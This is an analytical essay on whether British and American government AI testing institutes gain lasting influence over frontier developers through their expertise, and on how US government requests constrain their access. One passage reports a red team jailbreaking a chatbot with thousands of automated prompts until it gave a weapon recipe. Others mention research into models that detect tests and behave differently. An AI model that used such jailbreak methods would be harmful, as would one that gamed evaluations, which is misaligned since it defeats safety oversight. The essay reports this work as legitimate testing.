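# Government AI Safety Institutes' Testing Expertise as a Source of Influence over AI Developers

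## What government AI institutes do and what early access means

A government AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses in the protections around them. The British and American institutes do some of this testing before a model's public release, which is called pre-deployment access. No law in Britain requires a company to hand over a model, so the testers work with whatever the frontier developers (companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models) choose to give them. Why the companies agree, and whether their agreement gives governments any lasting influence over them, depends partly on the institutes' money, people and legal standing, and partly on what "access" includes in each case.

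### The British institute

Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park. Its first researchers came from the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had announced that April and given £100 million. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it three jobs: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic safety research, and to pass information between companies, governments and the public. The evaluations were to cover misuse (help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons), harm to society, and the risk that people lose control of a system. They were also to test safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests.

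Ministers wrote that the institute "is not a regulator". It would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for release decisions, and its channels for sharing information would be voluntary. They acknowledged that its research would depend on access to frontier systems. The leading companies had pledged "priority access" to the institute's predecessor, the Taskforce, and the government said only that it would seek the same for the institute.

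In February 2025 the Labour government renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and focused it on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Some observers took the new name as a sign that bias and free speech were no longer on its agenda. Loss of control remained a concern. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, warned in a letter to both Houses of Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

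The institute moved in July 2026, when Andy Burnham's incoming government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is now part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new body that contains Number 10 and the core functions of the Cabinet Office. (The UK government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, gives the destination as the Cabinet Office.) The move put AISI closer to the prime minister but did not add to its legal powers.

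AISI is well funded compared with similar bodies. The New York Times, in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reported that it had roughly 100 staff, drawn from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million in public funding. An October 2026 spending plan expands its funding further, according to EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (2026). Staff below the senior leadership earn at most £145,000 a year, and many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join. The institute's funding has always been conditional, though. In 2023 the government promised to maintain the Taskforce's annual funding for the rest of the decade only if the institute could show a continuing need for it.

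Ministers have not promised AISI legal powers, despite several chances to do so. In July 2025, an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, meaning legal authority to demand a model and penalise refusal. Feryal Clark replied in the written answer *AI Security Institute* (2025) that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use. Baroness Lloyd (2025) took the same position in the House of Lords that October, when asked about binding regulatory functions.

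In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, compared the work ahead to that of the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He argued that earlier factory laws had achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. This is a good argument for building expertise, but the Factory Act of 1833 also gave the inspectors a right to enter any working mill, and AISI's hundred experts have no equivalent right.

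### The American centre and the other institutes

The United States founded an AI Safety Institute in the same month as Britain, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with it in August 2024 that covered major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a turn away from regulation, but the testing continued. In 2026 CAISI also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

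In October 2026 the centre's name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. CAISI is still the more convenient name because nearly all of the centre's record dates from before the change.

The US centre is much smaller than AISI. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), gave its allocation as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, which would put AISI's at roughly $80 million. A new director lost the job within days of being hired in April, a replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since.

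CAISI has moved closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by The Information, described a plan for three senior officials to report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that findings could be softened to suit the industry. Others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. Either way, an American developer that deals with CAISI is dealing with people close to the president, which may matter more than anything in the text of an agreement.

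Some of CAISI's work involves no access to unreleased models. Under a research and development agreement announced in February 2025, it worked with the company Scale AI on a chemistry test, DualChem, which Scale published in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale supplied the skill in building tests, while the government supplied knowledge of the risks and chose chemistry as the subject. DualChem has 600 questions about procedures with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale put them to roughly 30 frontier models, which often identified a question as dual-use but answered it anyway. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said that governments need their own tests because models learn the widely distributed ones. DualChem's developers withheld its data for that reason.

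Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea have set up institutes too. Most are small. Japan's employs about 23 people, and Canada's has CA$50 million over five years. The European Union's AI Office belongs to the same international network but is a different kind of body. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

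### What access can consist of

"Access" covers several quite different things, and a company can grant one while refusing another.

The most basic form of early access lets testers type prompts and read the answers, much as paying customers do later. A red team (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses) can do a good deal with this. In a test observed by The New York Times, AISI's red team asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and it declined. The team then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and the chatbot eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest model.

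When a model refuses an ordinary query, testers cannot tell whether it lacks the dangerous knowledge or its safeguards are blocking the answer. Breaking the safeguards takes time that testers could otherwise spend measuring that knowledge, and whatever they extract is only a lower bound on how much the model has.

Testers can measure a model's abilities directly if the developer gives them a version with reduced safeguards, either a copy trained less to refuse requests or one with its filters turned off. This matters most for weapons and cyberattacks, where the worry is what the model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards or stole it. Sharing this version is also riskier, because it will answer questions that the public product would not.

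At a higher level of access, developers also tell testers how the safeguards work, including which filters sit between the user and the model, what the monitoring looks for, and what happens to an account after an alarm. Testers who know the design can aim at its weak points and can tell whether the model's training or a separate filter blocked an answer. A real attacker would have to work this out by trial and error, but testers who have only a week would rather start with that knowledge.

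The deepest form of access is inspection of the model's internals, meaning the numerical weights produced by training and the activity inside the network as it works on an answer. Testers can use the weights to retrain a model and check for dormant abilities, and they can examine the internal activity for signs that a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. AISI studies whether models do this, a question that testers who see only the finished answers have to approach indirectly. AISI's level of access varies by developer and model, but according to The New York Times, its researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained.

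Institutes don't need permission to study open-weight models, because developers publish the weights and anyone can download them and examine the internals. Comparing these models with closed ones gives a rough idea of what an institute would miss if the leading companies shut it out. The AI Security Institute tested recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyber tasks and found that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. So on cyber, at least, an institute without developers' cooperation would be about half a year behind, which is a long time in this field.

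All of these forms of access are less useful when testers have little time. The voluntary system sets no minimum testing period, and the length usually depends on the developer's release date. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the testing period for its own staff and outside groups from months for earlier models to days. Testers can attack a model's safeguards in a few days, but an experiment on whether a chatbot helps novices with laboratory work requires recruiting people and watching them for weeks. Testers can also continue working after release. AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it in April 2026, and was the only government body outside the United States to get the model for safety testing.

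The institutes have even more discretion over what they publish. The UK government wrote in 2023 that its institute would share results "as appropriate", which allows it to withhold both security and commercial secrets. AISI publishes a good deal, but it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. In the US, CAISI stopped releasing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, and by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why. A finding that stays private harms a developer much less than one that makes the news, so developers are more willing to grant access when institutes can keep findings private. But keeping them private also removes one of the few ways an institute without legal powers could put pressure on a company.

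### Influence, leverage and goodwill

AISI describes its aim as working with developers and others "to affect how AI is developed". That is influence in the broadest sense, meaning any effect an institute has on what a developer does, including changes the developer is glad to make. When AISI's red team finds a vulnerability and the company patches it, the institute has had influence, though the company presumably wanted the patch. Leverage is the narrower ability to get a developer to do something it would otherwise prefer not to do, such as postponing a profitable release. Goodwill is a developer's willingness to cooperate when refusing would bring no penalty. An institute can have plenty of influence through goodwill without any leverage, and outside observers can go years without being able to tell which it has.

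The sociologist Richard Emerson supplied a way to think about the difference in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). Emerson defined the power of A over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

An institute has power over a developer to the extent that the developer depends on it. That dependence grows with how much the developer wants what the institute can provide, whether knowledge, reassurance or a credible outside verdict, and shrinks with how easily the developer can get it elsewhere. Even a superb test therefore gives the institute very little power if a private firm could run it equally well.

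The institute also depends on the developer, because each company is the only source of its own unreleased models and AISI cannot do its job without them. Emerson listed four ways such an imbalance can shift. The weaker party can come to want the resource less, find another source for it, make the stronger party want more of what it offers, or cut off the stronger party's alternatives, typically by forming a coalition. An institute can hardly stop wanting to test frontier models, and open-weight models are a second-best source. It can still make its own tests more valuable to developers, or act with other governments so that developers have fewer alternatives.

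The developer's side of the decision fits into one line. A developer grants access when

b + p × s > c

Here b is the value of the testing to the developer beyond what its own staff or a private tester could provide. The penalty for refusing is s, and p is the chance that anyone imposes it. The burden of cooperating is c, which covers staff time, delay to the release, the risk of a leak, embarrassment over a bad result, and the displeasure of anyone who would rather the institute did not see the model. Each level of access has its own b and c, so a company may readily allow ordinary queries but hesitate to share the model's weights.

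Under pure goodwill p × s is zero, and the developer cooperates only while b exceeds c. If b is 5 and c is 3, it grants access, but if c rises to 8, it refuses. A penalty can preserve access, though even a heavy one does little if nobody expects it to be imposed. With a penalty of 40 and a one-in-ten chance of its being imposed, p × s is 4, so b + p × s is 9 and the company still grants access. If the chance is halved, the total falls to 7 and the company refuses.

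The penalty can be a fine, a lost government contract, bad publicity, or a law that ministers bring in because companies would not cooperate. When Narayan said in October 2026 that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", a developer had some reason to put p above zero, although no British statute yet set a value for s. Pure goodwill is therefore hard to identify, because a company that cooperates to keep legislation away is acting voluntarily in law but not from goodwill as defined above.

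The institute can have some leverage even when p × s is zero. If b is 5 and c is 3, the developer gains 2 from the arrangement, and the institute could in principle demand a change that reduces that gain by up to 2 as a condition of continuing. The threat works only if the developer believes the institute would give up access to a frontier model, which is hard to believe when the institute's mission depends on seeing such models.

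The British government attributes AISI's early access to what developers gain from its testing (b). Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a government spokesperson telling the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI "is very well respected by developers" and "that is why it has early access". That may well be right, and a large b can support cooperation for a long time. But while the burden of giving access (c) stays low, a developer that finds the tests useful and one for which refusing would be too damaging will both hand over their models. They behave differently only when c rises, as it did in the autumn of 2026. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* relayed a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Weeks later, the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*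 (2026) that AISI was testing the newest generation of models.

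## The case that testing expertise gives governments lasting influence

In February 2026 The Economist ran an article headlined "Britain is the closest the world has to an AI safety inspector". Those who expect AISI's influence to last think it can manage without an inspector's right of entry, because developers will find a body that is good enough at testing too useful to give up.

Rishi Sunak is the best-known holder of this view. In an October 2023 speech, covered in Reuters' *UK's Sunak says governments, not companies, should assess AI risks*, he said companies should not be "marking their own homework". He said only governments could properly assess the risk to national security, but Britain would not "rush to regulate". In May 2026, he explained how government testing and restraint on regulation were connected in Tools and Weapons' *AI's Mythos Moment*, a podcast interview with Microsoft's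 president, Brad Smith. He said the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had visited Downing Street in 2023 to warn him that their models were improving faster than they had expected and that political leaders needed to prepare. He set up AISI as a technical body whose staff could talk to the companies' engineers as equals. He said that making clear it was not a regulator was "key to buying the trust of the labs to provide their models".

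On this account, AISI's lack of legal power partly explains its access, because developers show more to people who cannot punish them. Sunak has an interest here, since he advises Microsoft and took a paid post as senior adviser to Anthropic. ACOBA, the committee that vets former ministers' jobs, gave its advice on the Anthropic post in *Business Appointment Application* (2025). But Sunak was making much the same argument before he advised either company.

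AISI describes its own purpose more modestly. AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two aims for its work on safeguards: to help governments understand AI's risks, and to help developers make their systems more secure. Nobody has set out the full case for lasting influence as a formal argument, but it can be put together from these statements and from what developers say about the testers:

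1. Developers need knowledge that governments hold and that companies cannot easily get elsewhere.
2. Developers gain when a body that the public trusts checks their models.
3. Each round of cooperation makes the next more useful, so leaving becomes costly.
4. Shared tools, and staff who move between government and industry, spread the institute's methods.
5. An institute's influence over developers can therefore grow without legal force.

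Knowledge and public trust make testing valuable to a developer (b). Repeated cooperation is supposed to raise that value over time, so that the burden of cooperating (c) is less likely to exceed it after a sudden increase. Tools and staff matter because they can affect how a company tests its models even if the company gives the institute no access.

### What a developer gets from a government tester

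The UK government wrote in 2023 that only governments could test for national security risks, because the tests required "very sensitive knowledge". Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) similarly credits governments with "unique capabilities" in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) calls the two institutes' expertise "critical". Anthropic adds that this knowledge is useful when the testers also understand machine learning. An intelligence agency may know how a weapons programme works but not how to get past a chatbot's filters, while a private red team may know only how to get past the filters.

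An institute that tests several companies' models also learns things that no single company could learn by hiring more testers. The government pointed out in its 2023 paper that competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what AI firms can tell one another, and suggested that the institute could act as a "trusted intermediary". If AISI found the same weakness in two companies' safeguards, it could warn a third without naming the first two.

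This part of the case would fail if private testers without security clearance found the same problems just as quickly. It could also fail for Britain even if it holds for governments in general. The leading Western developers are mostly American and can work with CAISI, so secrets that the British and American governments both know give Britain little influence over those companies.

One argument rests on public trust, since outsiders cannot verify the tests a company runs on itself. Sunak told Smith that developers sell their products in democracies and will face a backlash if citizens think the technology is unsafe. A serious accident, he said, would bring an overreaction and "very cumbersome regulation". A developer might therefore accept public testing to protect itself against these risks. OpenAI lists "accountability and trust" among the benefits of outside analysis, though it doesn't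 say how valuable they are to the company.

Sunak also hoped that the institutes would accept one another's results. Smith compared this to aviation, where an aircraft certified in one country can land in others. No such arrangement exists yet for AI, but it would be a large commercial benefit to developers, who could have a model tested once rather than in a dozen countries.

The argument from trust would fail if customers, investors and regulators treated tested and untested models alike. It would be nearly as weak if they accepted a private firm's certificate as readily as a government's.

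### Why leaving might become costly

Anthropic and OpenAI both stress how long their work with the institutes went on. Anthropic writes that sustained collaboration lets outside teams "develop deep system expertise" and find more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation would. The company was in daily contact with the testers at critical times. It gave them versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, documents on how the safeguards worked, and live scores from the classifiers (the filters that judge whether an exchange is dangerous). OpenAI's engineers met AISI's team about once a week between May and August 2025 and built special configurations for it to attack. OpenAI concluded that continuing work yields more than one-off tests before a release.

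A new tester would have to learn all this from the beginning, and the developer's engineers would have to teach it. Suppose a developer values the testing at 5 and the burden of cooperating rises to 8. The developer would refuse, but if years of joint work had raised the value to 9, it would keep cooperating. The institute would then have influence that survives some pressure without legislation.

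However, a developer deciding whether to stay should consider how useful the testers' knowledge will be for its next model, not the time that engineers have already spent, which it cannot recover by staying. Some of the testers' knowledge goes out of date quickly because developers replace their models every few months and sometimes redesign the safeguards around them. The disadvantage of leaving may therefore level off after the first year or so.

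Google DeepMind has extended its relationship with AISI beyond testing. Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that the company had worked with the institute since November 2023 and would now share proprietary models, data and ideas for joint research. The research subjects include ways to monitor a model's written reasoning and the effects of AI on people's wellbeing and the labour market. If Google DeepMind left the partnership, it would lose research colleagues and joint publications as well as a tester, but it would not break a contract. DSIT (2025), then the government's science department, described the memorandum in its announcement as voluntary, not legally binding and free of financial commitments.

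The companies' praise is good evidence that they found the work useful, but weaker evidence that they would find it hard to stop. On the same day in September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their work with partners they hoped to keep, and neither discussed what it would do if cooperation became more burdensome. The claim that developers have much to lose by leaving would be refuted if, as the burden grew, a developer with years of joint work withdrew as readily as a newcomer and its safeguards were no worse afterward.

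### Inspect and influence through tools

Inspect, AISI's software for building and running tests of AI models, is the best example of influence that does not require access. AISI made it open source in May 2024, so anyone can use or alter it for free.

In the AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, a test has three parts. A dataset contains the questions, each with a correct answer or guidance for marking. A solver puts the questions to the model and can prompt it to reason step by step, review its own draft or work with other software. A scorer marks the result by comparing text or having a model grade it.

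One example in Inspect's documentation tests whether a model can keep track of what people believe. In one question, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to a pantry, and the model has to say where Hannah will look for it. The solver prompts the model to reason, answer and criticise its answer, and a grading model compares the result with the expected answer, "pantry". A user with access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI or Mistral can run the same test on them by changing the model's name in the command. Inspect logs each run, which makes it easier for others to check or repeat the work.

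Tests of agents, which can write and run code, need more supporting software. Inspect can confine agents to a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment that is slow to build. Apollo Research, a London company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, tried Inspect for three months and then dropped its own software. According to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, Apollo said that Inspect had features "which would take us months to build ourselves", and it now builds all its new tests on Inspect. METR, a research group in Berkeley that studies how well models act on their own, has built its testing platform on Inspect and contributes code. Other government bodies also use Inspect. More than 240 people have contributed to the main program, and a companion collection offers over 200 ready-made tests. AISI's announcement does not name any frontier developer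 as a user.

Developers can still encounter Inspect through outside testers. Google DeepMind uses Apollo as one of its testers, so it may receive results produced with AISI's software even if AISI has had no access to the model. The people who write shared software also make many small decisions for its users, such as what a log records by default and how an agent's tools connect to its sandbox. OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) argues that openness builds trust, because independent researchers can inspect the code. It also credits the institute with shaping what industry discusses, for example by testing whether models can improve themselves.

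The institute's methods have also spread to other governments. The New York Times reported that Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, met government leaders in Australia in 2025, and that Australia opened its own institute the next year. AISI's June 2026 playbook describes the equipment and working practices behind its tests, partly for organisations that want to build "their own AISI". If several governments test in the same way, a developer that avoids testing in one country may face the same test in another.

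But by giving its tools away, AISI also makes itself easier to replace. A private tester can now get for free what once took months to build, so in Emerson's terms, Inspect improves developers' alternatives. Inspect gives AISI a good deal of influence over how people test but very little leverage over developers, because AISI cannot take the software back from a company that denies it access, and Inspect does not determine which result should delay a release.

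In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say Inspect could become the standard for public bodies, private testing firms and the developers themselves if the government keeps supporting it. They also want AISI to help set requirements for firms that check AI used in critical national infrastructure. There might then be some pressure to use Inspect, but it would come from government contracts and certification. The case for influence through tools would fail if testers used Inspect only to run the tests they would have run anyway, or if they could switch to other software without changing their methods.

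### Staff who move between AISI and industry

The AI Security Institute (AISI) recruits from the companies it tests. Its technical staff includes former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its founding plan also allowed for companies to lend it people. Marta Granados Hernández, a Google policy fellow writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that hiring from DeepMind and other leading labs helped build trust with the companies. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The sale showed independence at a large financial cost, since Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for $900 billion by May 2026.

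Staff who leave AISI can take its methods to their next employer, and they know whom to call in government. Some staff call their time there a "tour of duty", which suggests that they do not expect to stay. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, is founding an AI company in San Francisco, and JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, founded Meridian Labs. Sunak also says that the Labour government kept some members of his original team, so their relationships with the companies survived a change of party.

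Staff moves can also give the labs influence over the institutes. Recruits from the labs bring the labs' ideas about which risks matter, and a tester who hopes to return to industry may be reluctant to embarrass a future employer. Counting how many people have moved would not show which effect is larger. If companies that employed many former AISI staff tested their models no differently from companies that employed none, this part of the case would be wrong.

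### The claim that carries the most weight

The case depends most on the claim that developers come to have a lot to lose by leaving. Secret knowledge and public trust can explain why a developer cooperates today, but if the burden of cooperating grows large enough, it will outweigh any benefit that stays the same size. A voluntary arrangement can therefore withstand more pressure each year only if developers also have more to lose each year by ending it. Tools and former staff may preserve some influence after access ends, but only over methods.

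Some who hold the view now rely on this less. *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule* (Olson, 2025) quotes Sunak as saying in November 2025 that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate." Six months later he told Smith that governments "probably can't just have an ad hoc approach to this anymore". He now wanted developers to submit models above some threshold to an independent expert body, preferably one linked to government.

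Luke Cavanaugh, a fellow at the research group GovAI, made a similar shift within four months. In July 2026, *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) attributed AISI's early access to Anthropic's Mythos to the trust it had earned, and listed the institute among the things Britain could offer the United States and China in return for their technology. By November, after the autumn's interruption, Cavanaugh and Camilleri were warning that AISI could no longer take its privileged access for granted. They still thought it could shape the field, but mainly through Inspect, research and the British market for AI testing.

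## The case that access depends on permission

Sceptics can accept that AISI is good at testing and still doubt that this gives it any influence over developers, because others can end the testing. Some point to the companies, which share models only while it suits them. Others point to the US government, which can stop American companies from sharing models even when they want to. AISI loses access in either case, but a policy that overcomes a company's reluctance may do nothing about an objection from the US government.

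### The argument from company goodwill

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that because AISI has no legal powers, its access depends on the companies' goodwill. If AISI loses that goodwill, it loses its influence too. The companies also decide which model to hand over, when to do it, how much the testers may see, and whether to act on the results.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the effects of AI on society, saw problems with all of these choices when AISI was six months old. Its *Safety first?* (2024) cited press reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the early access it had requested to their latest models, despite their promises around the Bletchley summit. When AISI did get access, it could usually only send prompts through a software connection and could not examine the training data.

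The institute also warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which the public gets a different version of a model from the one AISI tested. Small changes to a product can alter a model's behaviour and override its safety features, so a good test result may not apply to the released version. This can happen without bad faith, since a developer may keep adjusting a model until launch.

Many evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute that current tests suited companies better than the public or regulators. Companies had commercial reasons to look first at performance and safety problems that might embarrass them, even if other problems would do more harm to society. A tester that needs the companies' permission has a reason to accept these priorities, so the companies could influence AISI's work without refusing it access to a model.

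AISI has no more control over what happens after a test than over whether it gets access. In a written answer of April 2026, reproduced by Westminster Brief, Narayan described AISI's role as assessing safeguards with the companies and suggesting "mitigations". Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that AISI can advise a developer to reduce a risk but cannot make it do so. A drug regulator, by contrast, can keep a medicine off the market until the manufacturer produces the evidence it requires.

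In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* similarly concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. A company that agrees with a finding will probably fix the problem anyway, so the power to require a fix matters mainly when the company thinks AISI is wrong or that the fix is not worth the delay.

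With better testing, AISI would know more about a risk, but nobody would be required to reduce it. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute said in July 2026 that AISI had built world-class technical capacity but was still disconnected from regulatory action.

### What a company loses by refusing

The best reply is that refusing AISI access puts a company at a disadvantage even without a law. The company loses findings that may depend on secret government knowledge and a public check that might reassure customers. Ministers could increase the pressure by drawing attention to the refusal. In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, in a statement carried by Wired-Gov, called on the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models for testing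 before release, which would need no new law.

AISI's record since 2024 gives this reply some support. By late April 2026 it had tested more than 30 models. That July, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, Narayan told Parliament that AISI was already getting early access to recent core frontier models. Companies that were slow to share their models in 2024 seem to have become more willing, though no British law required them to. The number of models is a crude measure, however, because it doesn't show how deeply AISI could examine each one or what the developer did afterwards.

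Some people who want AI legislation think that regulatory powers would be bad for AISI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends a narrow law on frontier AI but says that turning AISI into a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. Some evidence from Brussels supports this. In RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary for the London defence think tank, Louise Marie Hurel writes that AI companies are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. But the AI Office can insist on access, so it needs the companies' trust less. Britain could also give the powers to another body. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release.

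SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* says that ministers once planned to put AISI into law to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. That might have made it harder for a later government to abolish the institute, but it would not by itself have obliged a company to submit a model.

Naming companies that refuse works only if the public blames them for refusing, and a company acting at the White House's request can blame the White House. The events of autumn 2026 are therefore awkward evidence for the argument from goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that the companies' goodwill is "no longer certain", but their example is a government's decision, the White House's September request that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold new models from AISI. They also mention that in the same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was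 calling on governments to "pace the frontier", which hardly suggests that Anthropic had lost interest in public oversight.

### The argument from US consent

A senior US official gave Politico a short explanation of the September request: "Because they're American companies". Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports the official as adding that the United States had followed this policy with every new frontier model. Behind the remark is an argument with three premises:

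1. Most of the leading developers outside China are American.
2. The US government can order them to withhold a model, or ask them to.
3. They will usually comply, because Washington can help or harm them far more than London can.

If all three are true, AISI keeps its access only while Washington allows it, however much the companies value its tests.

Few dispute the first premise. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that firms based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most advanced models. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because it has its headquarters in London, though its parent company is American.

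The claim that access depends on permission became much harder to doubt in June 2026. Hurel describes a letter in which Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The wording made no exception for British government testers.

Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone until the controls ended on 1 July. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), which presents a white paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, says export controls had never before restricted a live AI service.

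The evidence that companies also comply with informal requests is newer and less complete. Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*.

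The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, citing CNBC, reports that by August both OpenAI and Anthropic needed government approval for their lists of early-access partners. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Anthropic appears to have complied in September too, as Stan quotes its announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations".

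Hurel attributes this readiness partly to commercial interest and partly to fear. Contracts with the American security establishment are lucrative, and being a trusted partner of the government can give a company an advantage over competitors. The government had also already designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Hurel thinks a company in that position has little leverage to refuse. The June order showed, in Hurel's words, that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded".

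Companies do sometimes promise to resist. Hurel gives the example of Microsoft, which told European governments it would go to court if anyone ordered it to suspend its cloud services there. But Microsoft was protecting a large business. AISI gives a developer useful findings but very little revenue, so a developer has much less reason to fight its own government over AISI's access.

The argument from US consent is therefore a bigger problem for AISI than the argument from goodwill. Better tests can win over a hesitant company by raising b, the value of the testing to the developer. But they help much less if the main burden of cooperating is now the US government's displeasure, which AISI cannot reduce by being more useful to the company.

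### Why Washington might want AISI to keep testing

AISI's tests may still be useful to Washington. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to ensure American systems were secure before partners received the models. AISI could help, since any weakness it finds in an American model is also a danger to American users. It is also much better funded than its US counterpart, and Washington benefits from its work without paying for it. The stated policy also concerned the order of testing, and would still allow AISI to test a model before release if the US review finished early enough.

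Shutting allies out also has longer-term drawbacks. Hurel expects it to encourage other countries to build their own models, or to adopt Chinese open-weight ones that Washington cannot switch off. The Surrey authors compare this to satellite navigation, where the mere possibility that the United States would deny the GPS signal persuaded Europe to fund Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou.

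I find the satellite comparison less persuasive for testing than for ordinary use.

Few people would notice if AISI lost a few weeks with a new model, unlike when a government cuts off a service that millions rely on. Galileo also took well over a decade to come into service, and a consequence that distant may not matter much to officials worried about this month's release.

Washington withdrew its request in October, after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that American developers could again give AISI early access "without running afoul" of the administration. The reversal fits the view that Washington sees some value in British testing. It also fits the argument that access depends on US consent, because the companies were waiting for permission and Washington gave it.

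### Why the remedies differ

A legal duty to submit models to British testers would overcome a company's reluctance. In October 2026, ministers who had long resisted such powers took a step towards one by tabling a clause that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. An agreement with Washington would resolve American objections. The Surrey paper recommends that Britain negotiate guarantees of access between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. The recommendation was meant for critical infrastructure, but a guarantee could also cover testers, for instance by fixing how long AISI must wait after a US review begins.

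The developer's decision rule from earlier, b + p × s > c, shows why neither remedy can replace the other. Suppose again that a developer values the testing at 5 and puts the burden of cooperating at 3.

- **The company becomes reluctant.** An awkward result just before a launch raises the cost to 8, and the company refuses. A British duty with an expected penalty of 10 brings the left side to 15, so the company hands over the model. An agreement with Washington changes nothing, because Washington was not the obstacle.
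- **Washington objects.** Its displeasure adds 20 to the original cost of 3, for a total of 23. The British duty still brings the left side only to 15, so the company refuses and risks the penalty. An agreement that removes the objection brings the cost back to 3, and the company cooperates even without a duty.

A much larger British penalty might not solve the second problem. If Washington issued a formal order, as it did in June, the company would have to break one country's law or the other's, and it might prefer to withdraw its products from Britain. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested in 2024 that Britain could make access a condition of doing business in a market of nearly 70 million people. That is a serious threat to a company that is merely reluctant, but a weaker one to a company whose home government can stop it from exporting the model at all.

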